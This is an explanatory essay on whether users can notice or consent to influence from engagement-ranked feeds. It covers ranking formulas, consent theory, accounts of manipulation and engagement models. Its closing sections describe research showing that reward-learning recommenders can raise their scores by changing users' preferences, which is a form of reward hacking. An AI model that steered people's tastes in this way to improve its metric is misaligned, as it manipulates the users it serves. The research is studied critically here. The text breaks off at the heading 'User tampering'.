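# Can users notice or consent to influence from AI-selected content? Persuasion, reward learning and informed consent

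## How personalised feeds work and what informed consent requires

A personalised feed is a list of posts, videos or products that software picks and orders separately for each person who opens it. Instagram, X, YouTube and LinkedIn run such feeds, and Amazon orders its product search results in a related way. The software is a content-selection system, which engineers also call a recommender system. It uses machine learning to predict what a user will do with each item, and it tends to put first the items that the user will probably click, watch, like or reply to. These measured actions are usually called engagement, and ordering items by predicted engagement is called engagement-based ranking.

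A feed has to put something first, so it always has some influence on what its users read and watch. It is less clear whether this influence extends to what people believe and want, and whether they can notice it when it does. It is also unclear whether opening an account, accepting the terms and continuing to scroll amounts to informed consent. The answer depends partly on how a feed orders its content and partly on what informed consent means.

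### How a feed arrives at its order

The system first narrows the pool of items it could show. By the 2010s the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items, and no ranking model can score them all each time somebody opens an app (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026). Methods that need less computation therefore gather a shortlist. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how this worked at X, which published much of its recommendation code in 2023. Each request retrieved about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere on the platform. A simple statistical model then reduced that number. LinkedIn has a similar layer, which passes a few hundred candidates to the main ranking model (Gupta, *Connected Content Retriever*, 2026).

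A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways. On X, these included replies, reposts, likes, profile clicks, video views and negative feedback, and the model used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Instagram's owner, Meta, reports that Instagram's models also predict saves, follows and the time a person will spend.

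These estimates come from records of behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, calls the reasoning actuarial, like an insurer's, because the system bases its estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts. Sometimes an estimate reflects the person more than the post. On Instagram, people who often like posts get high predictions for nearly everything. The predicted chance of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

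The system now has several predictions for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1 and a reply at 15, and has to order two posts for one user.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post X | 0.10 | 0.01 | (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25 |
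| Post Y | 0.04 | 0.03 | (1 × 0.04) + (15 × 0.03) = 0.49 |

Post Y goes first, although the user is more than twice as likely to like Post X. If the platform cut the weight of a reply to 2 and the user and posts stayed the same, Post X would score 0.12 and Post Y 0.10, so Post X would go first. At a weight of 3, they would tie.

Li and Gao distinguish the predictions, which are a forecast, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 code a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply had a weight of 5.0. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms adjust their weights frequently. It also noted that negative feedback had a high weight in the 2023 code, which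 gave users some way to teach the system what they did not want.

Platforms also change what they optimise for. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube changed its main target from clicks to watch time. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations, that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails and that longer viewing brought in more advertising money. Both can be true, but the first suggests the change was for viewers and the second suggests it was for YouTube.

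Deployed systems are messier than the formula. Instagram multiplies some groups of terms together, and LinkedIn applies further business rules after ranking.

Users' responses to a feed become training data. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a model that LinkedIn first trained on three weeks of feed data and then updated daily. Each post that a member saw was one example, and the model learned to predict whether the member would linger on it, like it, comment on it or share it. Because LinkedIn had already selected the posts that members saw, the training data reflects those earlier selections as well as members' tastes.

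The formula also changes in response to users. At Instagram, an automated procedure tunes the formula's weights on live traffic to improve a few top-level metrics. Engineers can add or withdraw a new term within hours. They test every new term in a live randomised experiment, comparing users who get the change with users who do not.

### Informed consent in medicine

The idea of informed consent comes from medical care and research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), it displaced the view that "doctor knows best" during the twentieth century, and it gained support in research in reaction to abuses, including the Nazi experiments.

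The standard analysis lists four conditions around the act of consenting itself: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and competence. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, found more agreement on this list than on perhaps any other topic in the field. Somebody must tell the person what the proposal involves, and the person must understand it, act freely and be able to make the decision. A person can be competent to make one decision but not another, or competent today but not next week. A later list by Beauchamp and Childress, given in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, requires the disclosure of material information rather than every known fact.

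Faden and Beauchamp accept the conditions as a description of how hospitals and courts work, but not as a definition of consent. For example, a doctor who needs an operation may know enough about it without anybody telling her. They define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, in which a person substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free from control by others, and intentionally authorises somebody to carry it out. They include "substantially" because they reject the view that real consent is always out of reach.

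Authorising something also takes more than assenting to it. A person who authorises something knowingly hands over the authority to do it and accepts some responsibility for the result. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has assented but has not given permission. A user who taps past a page of terms to reach a video has also assented, but it is harder to say whether they have authorised anything.

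In a second, institutional sense of the term, consent counts if it satisfies the rules in force. Consent can qualify in one sense but not the other. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid as long as a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not. They also describe a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her twin after long and careful thought, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. Her consent is autonomous but has no legal effect. They treat autonomous consent as the standard for judging the rules. A click on "I agree" could therefore satisfy every rule without being autonomous consent.

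One could reasonably object that consent standards for medical operations don't apply to feeds. Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, but they do so because the important documents have used it that way, and they allow that it could be extended to any substantially autonomous authorisation. A stronger objection is that even doctors make many routine, low-risk decisions without asking for separate consent. Somebody who considers a feed a minor convenience could accept the whole medical account and still deny that feeds need consent. Whether they need it therefore depends largely on how much they influence users.

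### Consent in European data-protection law

European law has a definition of consent that applies directly to online services, but it covers only the processing of personal data. Article 4(11) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (European Parliament and Council, 2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The data subject is the person the data describe. The European Data Protection Board (2020) explains each part of the definition in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*.

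Consent is freely given if the person can refuse or later withdraw it without negative consequences. A photo-editing app that will not open unless users share their location for advertising fails this test. The European Commission gives the example of an online film service that asks new customers for their political beliefs. The Commission calls this "tied consent" because customers may think they must answer to get the films.

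Consent is specific only if it is given for a stated purpose, and separate purposes need separate agreement. The Board warns that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to qualify.

For consent to be informed, the person must know at least who is processing the data, which data, for what purpose, and that they can withdraw consent. Where relevant, the company must also tell them about certain automated decisions and the risks of sending data abroad. The Board adds that people sometimes need more information to genuinely understand the processing. Its minimum list does not include how the service may affect a person's choices or opinions.

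The last requirement, that consent be unambiguous, rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes, continued use of a website and blanket acceptance of general terms.

This standard is stricter in some respects than what many people would call agreeing. It is looser than the medical account in one respect, because it mainly concerns the request. The Board wants wording that an average person could easily understand, whereas Faden and Beauchamp ask whether the person giving consent did understand. Consent is also only one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data, so a company with another ground may not need it.

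### Data, personalisation and influence

A user of a feed might be agreeing to the use of their data, to a personalised service, or to kinds of influence that the system learns as it runs. People arguing about online consent often confuse these three.

In one of the Board's examples, a cable television network collects viewing records, with its subscribers' consent, to suggest films. The subscribers know which data the network uses and why, and they can see the suggestions and judge whether they are good. When the network later wants to let other companies target advertising at subscribers based on the same records, it needs new consent because the purpose is new.

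Suppose the network's software learns that one subscriber watches for two hours longer when a crime series tops her list after ten at night, and starts putting one there. No employee chose this, and the network may not know it is happening. The purpose is still to suggest programmes from her viewing history. She has agreed to that use of her records and to personal suggestions, but it does not follow that she has agreed to be nudged past her bedtime every night. Some would call this manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Even if it is something milder, nobody told her about it beforehand.

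A company can only disclose what it knows, and feed engineers learn many of the effects of a change by making it. Chen and colleagues had a test that needed only stored data to help decide which new terms to try in Instagram's formula. Their live experiments suggested that the test was good enough to screen candidates but not to rank them. Even specialists therefore had difficulty predicting effects on the platform's own metrics. Effects on what users believe or want are probably harder to predict, and an experiment that only counts visits and likes will not reveal them afterwards.

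A description would also go out of date, since the company may retrain the model every day and the weights can change within hours. It would have to be general, because the same formula affects people differently depending on their history. A notice can therefore explain the method, but not what it will do to a particular reader. Outsiders cannot easily supply that information either. Gamba and colleagues point out that the ranking models run on private infrastructure that nobody outside the company can inspect, with X's published code as an exception.

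Users could still consent to such influence. People who join a drug trial agree to effects that nobody yet knows. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a person can give broad authorisation within general guidelines, and that a patient could autonomously leave every treatment decision to the doctor. A platform could tell users which reactions it ranks for, that it experiments on them, and which effects it has found so far. American drug rules of 1966 required researchers to tell people that they might be put in a trial's comparison group, and a platform could do the same. A user who understood all that, and who could turn the system off or leave without losing much, might well be authorising open-ended influence. But she would have to understand that it was open-ended, which takes more than agreeing to "personalised content".

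Whether real users are in that position is an empirical question with four parts. The first is whether they notice the influence while it is happening. If they do not, it is hard to see how they could understand what they are agreeing to, or object to it later. The second is whether their use of a feed reflects what they want. Continued use is some sign of agreement if clicks and watch time are a good guide to people's wishes, but otherwise it may be a sign of little more than habit. The third is whether people can refuse, given the settings on offer and what they would lose by leaving. The fourth is whether people who have read a warning or an explanation understand more, or choose differently, than those who have not.

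## Philosophical arguments about manipulation and consent

Experiments and surveys can find out whether users notice a feed's influence and what it would cost them to refuse it. They cannot settle how much noticing, or how much freedom to refuse, is enough for consent. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued about that for years, mostly in debates about manipulation and privacy. Their complaints about personalised feeds add up to an argument with five premises:

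1. A feed influences its users strongly enough, or in such a way, that it needs their consent.
2. Consent to that influence is valid only if the user roughly understands it, is competent to judge it and can refuse it without losing much.
3. Many users do not understand it, because most of it is hidden from them.
4. Their continued use does not make up for this, because what people click on and watch is a poor guide to what they want.
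5. Many users cannot refuse without losing a good deal.

Therefore many users are under an influence that needs their consent, and they have not validly given it.

The conclusion does not depend on all five premises. If the first two hold, either poor understanding or the lack of a way out would be enough to defeat consent. The premise about continued use is meant to answer the objection that people who come back every day have agreed in practice.

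The second premise applies something like the medical standard to a phone app, which is reasonable only if the influence is serious enough. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, which critics usually support by saying that feeds manipulate people.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it if they tried. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open. A friend who argues for a holiday in Greece offers reasons, and a mugger leaves only one sensible option, but in both cases the other person knows how they are being influenced. On this account, manipulation includes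 lying and secretly playing on somebody's guilt, even if everything said to make them feel guilty is true.

An advertisement that gives a doctor's contact details on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. But Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement as manipulative if it were shown to people whom the advertiser suspected of being depressed, at the hours when they probably felt worst. They also think that a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers if it puts healthy food at eye level to steer them without their noticing, although the benefit might justify the manipulation.

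Susser, in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. This is hard with real shelves but routine online. He adds that people stop noticing tools they know well. Someone hammering a nail focuses on the nail rather than the hammer, and an experienced app user focuses on the videos and forgets about their ordering. An influence can therefore be hard to notice even if nobody has tried to hide it.

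Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms the process of deciding, whatever the outcome. They imagine a person who has fought a bad habit all their life and finds one day that it has gone. The person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. For the same reason, they hold that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it. They require only that people could, in principle, examine their motives and endorse them, not that people reflect on every decision. If they required reflection every time, most everyday decisions would fall short, including most of those people make while scrolling.

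The account also supports the premise about understanding. Telling people that somebody is manipulating them does not neutralise the effect, because they would also need to know who is doing it, how and why. Notices either leave out much of this information or are so long that they overwhelm the reader.

### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of his cases is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why, tries to ignore them, and begins to doubt her decision anyway. Another is Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir people up. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, and she still comes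 away more resentful of the media and the Left. Klenk thinks both women were manipulated, even though they recognised the influence.

He also objects more generally that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the buyer sees through him. Whether manipulation took place would then depend on the victim's alertness. Victims might seem partly to blame for failing to spot it, and governments might prefer educating the public to regulating manipulators.

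Susser and colleagues can answer this objection by saying that the salesman attempted manipulation and failed, just as a burglar who meets a locked door has attempted burglary, and that householders are not to blame for burglary. The cases are harder to answer but not decisive. Marianne has a general theory of how her feed works, but she does not know why a particular post reached her on a particular evening, or what it did to her mood before she noticed. Much of the influence on her could still be hidden.

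Klenk argues instead that a manipulator aims to get somebody to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. The person may have excellent reasons, but whether the influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. If an app's designers choose reminders to meditate because they help users see why meditating is worthwhile, the reminders are not manipulative. They are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway because they increase use of the app. Klenk later changed the label from carelessness to indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators are cunning and plan thoroughly.

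Klenk's definition is broad enough to cover much ordinary selling, as well as parents who distract a toddler instead of reasoning with her. He accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. But this makes his account less useful to someone arguing that feeds need users' consent, since showing that a feed manipulates its users would not be enough if harmless sales talk is manipulation too.

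### Feeds that nobody told to manipulate

A ranking formula has no intentions in any ordinary sense. The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the earlier example of the cable network whose software learned that a subscriber watches for longer when a crime series tops her list late at night.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|
| The software promotes the series at night and nobody at the network knows | Not manipulation, because nobody intended to exploit her | Manipulation, if the network wants longer viewing and does not care whether its method shows her any reason to watch |
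| The network finds out, keeps the practice and tells nobody | Manipulation, if it now means to exploit her tiredness | Manipulation, for the same reason as before |
| She knows exactly what the software is doing and it still works on her | Not manipulation, because nothing is hidden | Manipulation, for the same reason as before |
| The network recommends the series in order to show her why she might enjoy it | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

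Both definitions require someone with an aim. Klenk's is easier to meet, because wanting users to watch more counts as an aim. He also raises the possibility that the software itself is the manipulator. If so, he suggests, it might be unable to avoid manipulating, because most such systems could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That is less convincing as a general claim now that language models can discuss a user's reasons at length, but it still applies to a formula that adds up predicted clicks and replies.

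Others have tried to define manipulation without requiring intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, proposes looking at whether an influence is accidental. A feed's effect on viewing time is not accidental, even if nobody planned its effect on a particular subscriber, because the system keeps whatever raises viewing. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, writing in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022, edited by Jongepier and Klenk), compare manipulation by engagement-maximising systems to collective action, which nobody can trace to one person's intentions. Pepp and three co-authors suggest that people might speak as if machines manipulated them, even if this is not literally true.

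Anne Barnhill, in the same volume, doubts that settling the definition of manipulation is the best use of philosophers' time. She would ask what worries people when they call an influence manipulative, and then whether that feature is a problem. This approach seems right for feeds. The subscriber has some complaint if the network exploits her tiredness without telling her, whether or not this counts as manipulation. Her complaint is much weaker if the effect is five minutes of extra television, and we can't learn the size of the effect from a definition.

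### Wanting to want something

A woman opens a video app and spends an hour watching clips of strangers arguing. Nobody makes her watch, and in one sense she wants to, but she also wishes she did not want to.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous the distinction between first-order desires and second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A user's desire to watch is first-order, and her wish to be free of that desire is second-order. Frankfurt's standard example is an addict who hates being addicted. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown uses the distinction to argue that feeds make it harder for people to live by the desires they endorse. He thinks this happens even without manipulation or addiction, because feeds learn mainly from behaviour.

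Suppose a user skips one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next. A system that records only the twelve seconds cannot determine why the user stopped. Brown gives six possible explanations. The user may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or may have found this one eye-catching without preferring it to the one they skipped. They may think it a waste of time and want more videos like the skipped one, or think both a waste of time and want something else. They may have watched it because they hated it. Or they may not have watched it at all, because their spouse was talking to them.

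Brown slightly overstates his case when he says that current systems cannot track what users reflectively want. As he acknowledges, platforms also rank on estimates of quality, and some ask users for explicit feedback. Hiding a post or unfollowing an account also indicates what a user wants to see. But if clicks and viewing time dominate the score, his general point holds, and the woman could watch a thousand more clips without this showing that she is content with her feed.

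Her consent can still be valid, because consent does not require people to approve of their own desires. A smoker who wishes he did not smoke still buys his cigarettes voluntarily, and the shopkeeper does not wrong him by treating the purchase as agreement. This narrows the case for the fourth premise. Conflict between a person's desires does not cancel consent she has given on other grounds, but it does prevent a company from citing her viewing hours as proof that she consented.

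Second-order desires can mislead as well. Someone may wish to prefer long articles about trade policy only because her friends admire people who read them. Brown wants people to understand themselves as well as follow their considered wishes, and he thinks feeds sometimes help. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. The recommendations led her to a question that she then answered for herself. They could also have misled her, because a feed may show someone such material based on the neighbourhood they live in, and users usually cannot find out why they were shown it.

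### Unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent

*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (Richards and Hartzog, 2019) argues that online consent can be defective because it is unwitting, coerced or incapacitated. All three defects could plausibly occur on a feed. A man who accepts the terms without knowing that the app learns from his pauses has consented unwittingly. A parent whose child's school posts its notices only on one social network has little choice about joining. A seven-year-old is not competent to agree to the terms or the tracking.

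The first of these failures could affect nearly everyone, depending on what users know. The third mainly concerns children and some vulnerable adults, though exhaustion may also impair other adults' decisions late at night. "Coerced" is a strong word for most other users. An adult who deletes a video app loses some entertainment, and many people would hardly miss it. Leaving a network is harder for someone whose customers or relatives use it. The premise that many users cannot refuse is therefore more plausible for some platforms than for others, and it is weaker still where users can turn off personalisation and keep the service.

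Richards and Hartzog also say that digital consent is most reliable when people face the choice rarely, can vividly picture what could go wrong, and have good reason to take the decision seriously. Giving a kidney to a sister meets all three conditions. Joining a platform is infrequent, but few people can picture how a year of recommendations might affect them, and the sign-up screen doesn't encourage them to try. The later choices to watch one more clip come hundreds of times a week, and each looks trivial.

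### Murky consent

Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning the system of notices and consent "in droves". Levinson and Pozen (2026) find in *Disconsents* that American law as a whole has come to rely more on consent while doubts about it have grown. Bietti argues in *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) that relying on consent harms consumers, partly by burdening them with decisions they cannot meaningfully make.

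In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) proposes keeping consent but making it weaker. American privacy law often treats people as consenting if they keep using a service after it posts a notice. European law requires a clear act of agreement, but people click "accept" on a cookie banner mostly to get rid of it. Solove thinks both approaches produce fictions of consent, and that the European kind can be worse because a company with a documented "yes" feels entitled to do more with the data.

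Solove thinks the law should treat such consent as somewhere between yes and no. The consent would give a company a limited licence, which a regulator or court could find invalid if the company broke any of four duties. The company must obtain consent in a way that suits the risk, with pop-up warnings and delays for the riskiest uses. It must also respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid exposing them or society to unreasonable risk. Solove wants companies to be unsure whether their licence is valid, because he thinks uncertainty will make them careful. A company might fairly object that it cannot follow a rule if it only learns what the rule means after breaking it.

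He confines the argument to personal data, so applying it to influence is a small extension. A court could find that the cable subscriber's agreement did not cover the late-night crime series because she could not reasonably have expected it. Nobody would have to prove what she was thinking when she clicked.

Some scholars do not accept that real consent is out of reach. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer agree that existing mechanisms do not obtain actual consent, but object that most critics neither commit to a defensible theory of consent nor engage with plausible ways of improving it. Elvy's *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), an invited response to Solove, also looks for ways to make consent more meaningful.

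### The case for leaving users to choose

A defender of feeds can reject the premise that unnoticed influence requires informed consent. All media influence people, and newspaper editors choose front-page stories and booksellers choose window displays without asking permission. Susser and Grimaldi (2021) acknowledge in *Measuring Automated Influence* that influence is neither good nor bad in itself. Requiring informed consent for every unnoticed influence would rule out ordinary activities such as running a shop or telling a joke.

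Personalisation also gives people things they like. A teenager in a small town who loves Bulgarian choral music would have found little of it on local radio. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has defended targeted advertising in the same way, saying that people who have to see advertisements want relevant ones. A person who lets software choose what she watches may have sensibly decided not to spend her evening choosing. Solove himself observes that people often find decisions laborious and would rather avoid them.

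Some of the content people choose will absorb them for longer than they planned. Detective novels do this too, and few people think a novelist needs readers' informed consent to end a chapter on a cliffhanger. Adults are entitled to waste an evening, regret it and do the same the next day, without an expert declaring that their "real" self wanted to do something more worthwhile.

A law that sets aside flawed consent faces the charge of paternalism, the overriding of people's choices for their own good. People rarely know enough or deliberate enough, and others often manipulate them. Solove argues that if the law set aside every choice with these flaws, people would rarely be free to decide anything. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. They use the remark to object to manipulation, but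 it is an equally good objection to regulators who override people's choices.

### Replies to the defence

Comparing feeds to newspapers overlooks how feeds adapt to each person. Every reader of a newspaper gets the same front page, so rivals and critics can see it and complain about it. A novelist cannot rewrite the next chapter when a reader's attention drifts. A feed shows each person something different and changes it in response to what that person did a minute ago, which makes its influence harder to notice and possibly stronger. This does not prove that the influence needs consent, since a good waiter also adapts to each customer, but defenders of feeds cannot show that consent is unnecessary just by pointing to older media.

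Brown's twelve seconds are a problem for the appeal to taste. The teenager with the choral music is getting what she wants on any view. It is less clear that the woman with the car-park arguments is, and a defender who cites her viewing figures assumes that she wants what she watches, which is the point in dispute.

Paternalism is a good objection to a rule that locks adults out of an app after an hour, which would override their choices, but a poor objection to a rule that makes the company explain its ranking or let users pick another one. Brown discusses surveys about what people want to see, feeds run by outside organisations, and systems that users could instruct in ordinary language, all of which would give users' stated wishes more weight than they have now. He concedes that many people see no value in the controls they already have, so forcing everyone to fill in surveys would be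 a small imposition.

Even firm safety rules leave room for choice. Solove points out that shoppers may buy unhealthy food but cannot consent to buying tainted food, and that people may ride motorcycles although they are riskier than cars. It is hard to say which of these a feed resembles, but for most adults it seems closer to the motorcycle than to the tainted food, because it has real benefits and people know at least something about the risk. That judgement would change if the harms proved severe and users could not foresee them.

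### Disagreements about values and about facts

Evidence cannot settle some of these disputes. Suppose a feed secretly steered its users towards videos that made them healthier and happier. Susser and colleagues would still count this as a harm, because the users did not know why they were choosing as they did, but someone who cares only about welfare would not object. People also disagree about which of a person's desires should take priority when they conflict, and about how much inconvenience most people should bear to protect a vulnerable minority.

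Other disputes are about facts, including what users notice and what they lose by leaving. If most users understood their feeds well and could easily switch them off, the argument that they don't consent would fail for them, however one defines manipulation.

Susser and Grimaldi describe a study in which advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones, yet led to purchases less than 1% of the time. The advertisements reached over 3.5 million people. People who accept these figures could still disagree about the size of the influence. A regulator adding up effects across the population might call it substantial, while someone asking whether any one viewer lost control of a decision might call it negligible.

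It also matters whether a feed only detects what people want or also changes it. If it changes what they want, a user's satisfaction a year later is poor evidence that she would have agreed at the start, because the feed may have helped produce that satisfaction.

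## Mathematical models of engagement and changing preferences

A company that cares only about its users' happiness could still build a feed that makes them worse off. Mathematical models describe two ways this might happen. People may keep watching things they do not value, and the company may mistake their viewing for enjoyment. Software that plans ahead may also get more engagement by changing what people want than by giving them what they already want. A model can show that such harm follows from certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold on any real platform.

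### Watching more than one wants to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the company to a party host. When a guest finishes the potato chips, the host kindly brings more, although the guest was hoping he would take the bowl away.

One model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. The impulsive self reacts to what is on the screen and continues to the next item if it likes the current one. The considered self judges whether the session is worth the time. It decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only when the impulsive self loses interest.

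This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of the model. Suppose the time one item takes would be worth 1 to the user if she spent it elsewhere, and the company has two feeds to offer her.

| | Value of each item | Chance of continuing after each item | Average session | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 items | 2 × (2 − 1) = +2 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 items | 10 × (0.5 − 1) = −5 |

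Judged by engagement, feed B is five times as good. A user who foresees what it will do to her evening would refuse an app that offered nothing else. But suppose the app gives her feed B in some share *f* of her sessions, and she cannot tell beforehand which feed she will get. Her average net benefit is then

2 × (1 − f) − 5 × f = 2 − 7f

Opening the app leaves her no worse off as long as feed B fills at most 2/7 of her sessions. At exactly 2/7, her average session has grown from 2 items to about 4.3, two-thirds of the items she sees come from feed B, and her net benefit has fallen from 2 to zero. If feed B filled a larger share of her sessions, she would delete the app.

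This user is no worse off than if the app did not exist, because otherwise she would leave. But she has lost the benefit that feed A alone would have given her. Someone who underestimates the pull of feed B could keep coming back even though the app leaves them worse off. In both cases, daily use shows at most that the user thinks the app is better than nothing.

### When engagement is a good guide

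The full model has two probabilities where the illustration has one. After each item there is a chance *q* that the considered self still has something to gain from watching more. There is also a chance *p* that the item hooks the impulsive self, a quality that Kleinberg and his co-authors call moreishness. If *v* is the average value of an item and *W* the value of the same time spent elsewhere, then

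average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time until the user has had enough. The second part covers the time she spends after that, which lengthens the session and reduces her benefit. If her net benefit would be negative, she stays away, and both session length and benefit are zero.

Take *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5. With no moreishness (*p* = 0), the average session is 2 items and the net benefit is 4. If the company raises *p* to 0.5, the session grows to 3 items and the benefit falls to 3. At 0.8, the session reaches 6 items and the benefit is zero. Engagement has tripled, but if the company raises *p* any further, this user will suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with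 no net benefit.

Companies can usually vary other things too. If a company finds better videos, *v* and *q* may both rise, and longer sessions then mean happier users. Gripping videos may also be good ones, so benefit and engagement can rise together for a while before they diverge. The authors show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Otherwise the most engaging feed can fall short because it is more moreish, or because it offers less per item and takes longer to satisfy people. A cookery channel that spreads one recipe over six videos would do the latter, even if its viewers had no trouble with self-control.

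A company cannot distinguish these cases using session lengths alone, but it could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction falls once sessions pass a certain length, the content is probably moreish. The company could also insert breaks, since someone who is still enjoying the content will continue afterward, while someone who is only hooked may leave. And it could count how many people open the app, because a change that lengthens sessions but drives some users away is a bad sign.

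The model assumes that users can estimate what an average session will be worth to them, and that they do not form habits. It also treats the considered self's judgement as what the user really wants, although that judgement, like second-order desires, can be mistaken. Field experiments have tried to measure how common such self-control problems are.

Engagement can also be a poor guide to users' benefit in other models. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), users choose the best item on offer or go elsewhere, yet a company that optimises for engagement can still leave them much worse off. The proposed remedy is to recommend some risky items that a user might love alongside the popular ones. Planning ahead can therefore help users as well as harm them, because if the company is patient enough, this policy comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and users, even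 though the company never measures users' benefit.

### Training the feed by refusing

A user who understands this might try to train her feed by ignoring content she would rather not see. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to work out what this would require.

In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening. Suppose she stays for ten songs when she accepts the singer and for four when she accepts calm music. The software maximizes listening, so it will keep offering the singer unless she turns the singer down more than 60% of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some pleasure now to get better suggestions later.

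Whether this is worth doing depends on how far ahead she plans. Shirali proves that users can steer the software only if they plan beyond a critical horizon; otherwise, it steers them. The horizon can be long, and it depends partly on other people, because the software predicts what one user wants from what similar users did. A small, slightly tiresome signal, such as an extra click to show lack of interest, can shorten it considerably.

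The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the software correctly infers users' strategies and responds optimally. But it weakens the reply that dissatisfied users can simply click on better things, because in the model, users who find it hardest to think past the next song are the least able to do so.

### Hidden incentives to change users

Everything so far has treated the user's tastes as fixed, including the ranking formula described earlier, which scores each post by the reactions it will probably get now. Software can instead use reward learning, which engineers call reinforcement learning, to choose today's post partly for its effect on next month's engagement. Some tastes are easier to serve, because there is more content for them or because people who have them click more predictably. Software trained this way could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes,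 even if no engineer told it to.

Researchers worked out much of this argument between 2020 and 2022, when companies such as Facebook and YouTube had begun to try reward learning in their products. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that software scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" if the training method keeps the software from detecting it. Short-sighted training usually hides it because the software gets no credit for the later effects of what it shows.

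They found that an extra layer of training can reveal the incentive. Their main example runs many copies of the software at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. A copy that happens to make its users easier to predict scores well and spreads, even though no copy plans ahead.

To test this, the researchers built a small game in which giving up half a point in one round earns a whole point in the next. Software trained to maximize only its score in the current round should never make that trade, and with ordinary training it almost never did. With the extra layer and a large number of copies, it often did. They then built a toy news service in which showing people a topic always made them more interested in it. With the extra layer, the software became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Because the researchers had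 written the influence into the simulation, they showed only that changing the training method increased it while the goal stayed the same.

The proposed fix was to keep moving each copy to a different set of users, so that it could not benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

Instagram automatically tunes its ranking weights on live traffic, which resembles such an extra layer. The toy experiments are a good reason to check what that kind of tuning does to users, but they are not evidence that Instagram's tuning changes anyone.

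### User tampering

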